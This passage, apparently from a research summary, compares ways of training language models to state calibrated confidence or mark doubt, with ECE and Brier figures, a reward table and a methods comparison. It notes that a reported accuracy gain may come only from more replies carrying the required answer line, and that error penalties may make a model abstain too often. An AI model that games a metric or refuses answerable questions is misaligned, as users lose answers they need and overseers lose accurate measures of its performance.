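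The first kind uses the squared-error reward for honest confidence. In a comparison on five question sets, this training cut the model's ECE from 0.357 to 0.036. The share of wrong answers that the model gave with more than 50% confidence fell from 88.5% to 3.2%. The share of all answers that exactly matched the reference rose from 24.5% to 27.4%.

The trained model's confidence varied in a way that helped separate right answers from wrong ones. In a separate evaluation, it was right 35.8% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.166. Stating 36% confidence for every answer would have given a worse score of 0.230.

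Simpler methods worked less well. Asking the untrained model whether its answer was correct barely changed its ECE. Adjusting the temperature reduced ECE to between 0.166 and 0.185, but the model still gave more than half of its wrong answers with over 50% confidence. Training it to imitate examples of suitable confidence largely removed this overconfidence but made its answers less accurate.

For the marker, the reward depends on whether the answer is right and whether the model expressed doubt.

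| | No marker | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 5 | 3.5 |
| Wrong answer | −2 | 0 |

If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected reward is 7p − 2 without the marker and 3.5p with it. Using the marker therefore gives a higher expected reward when p is below 4/7, or about 57%. On the cough item, where the model has a 38% chance of being right, the expected reward is 1.33 with the marker and 0.66 without it.

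After this training, the share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38% to 59%, averaged over six question sets. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but the share of replies that ended with the required answer line also rose, from 59% to nearly 100%. If replies without that line counted as wrong, the original model was right in about 30% of the replies that had it, so the gain in accuracy could come entirely from more replies including the line.

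Guo and colleagues then added a small classifier that uses the model's internal activity around the marker to determine whether to search for more evidence. The combined system flagged 59% of answers, including 88% of the wrong ones. About a fifth of the flagged answers were right, as were 72% of the unflagged ones. The system would be useful for choosing answers to review, although a reviewer would have to check more than half of all answers.

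The flags were also useful for deciding when to look up evidence. With no searches, the untrained model gave an exact match on 25.9% of questions, and searching every time raised this only to 28.4%. The model trained to state its confidence reached 41.6% while searching on 48.1% of questions, and the one trained to use the marker reached 40.9% while searching on 61.4%. Prompting for the flags without training wasn't enough, since the untrained model reached only 21.8% when asked for a confidence figure and 20.5% when asked for a marker.

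Neither kind of training makes the model abstain. The marker and the confidence figure reduce forced commitment only if a program or a person acts on them.

### Comparing the methods

No single method is enough when the options may not include the correct answer and the user needs to know how far to trust a reply. A developer could let the model decline to answer and also calibrate its confidence in the answers it does give. The table also includes penalties in the training reward.

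| Method | Forced commitment | False certainty | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option to decline | Reduces it in most tests | No direct effect | The model declines some questions it could answer |
| Safety prompt | Reduces it | Effect not reported | Some loss of accuracy on intact questions |
| Conformal prediction | Shows rival options instead of forcing one choice | Avoids a single confident answer when the set has several options | Long sets; needs probabilities and calibration questions |
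| CaliDist | Helps only if low confidence leads to abstention | Reduces it when probabilities are available | Extra runs and about 200 questions with known answers |
| Self-generated distractors | Helps only if low confidence leads to abstention | Reduces it, mainly when probabilities are available | Extra runs |
| Training to state confidence | Helps only if someone acts on the figure | Reduces it on open questions | Retraining; untested on multiple choice |
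| Training to mark doubt | Flags doubtful answers but doesn't withhold them | Makes unmarked errors less common | Retraining; flags some right answers |
| Penalty for errors in training | Can reduce it | No direct effect | The model may learn to abstain too often |
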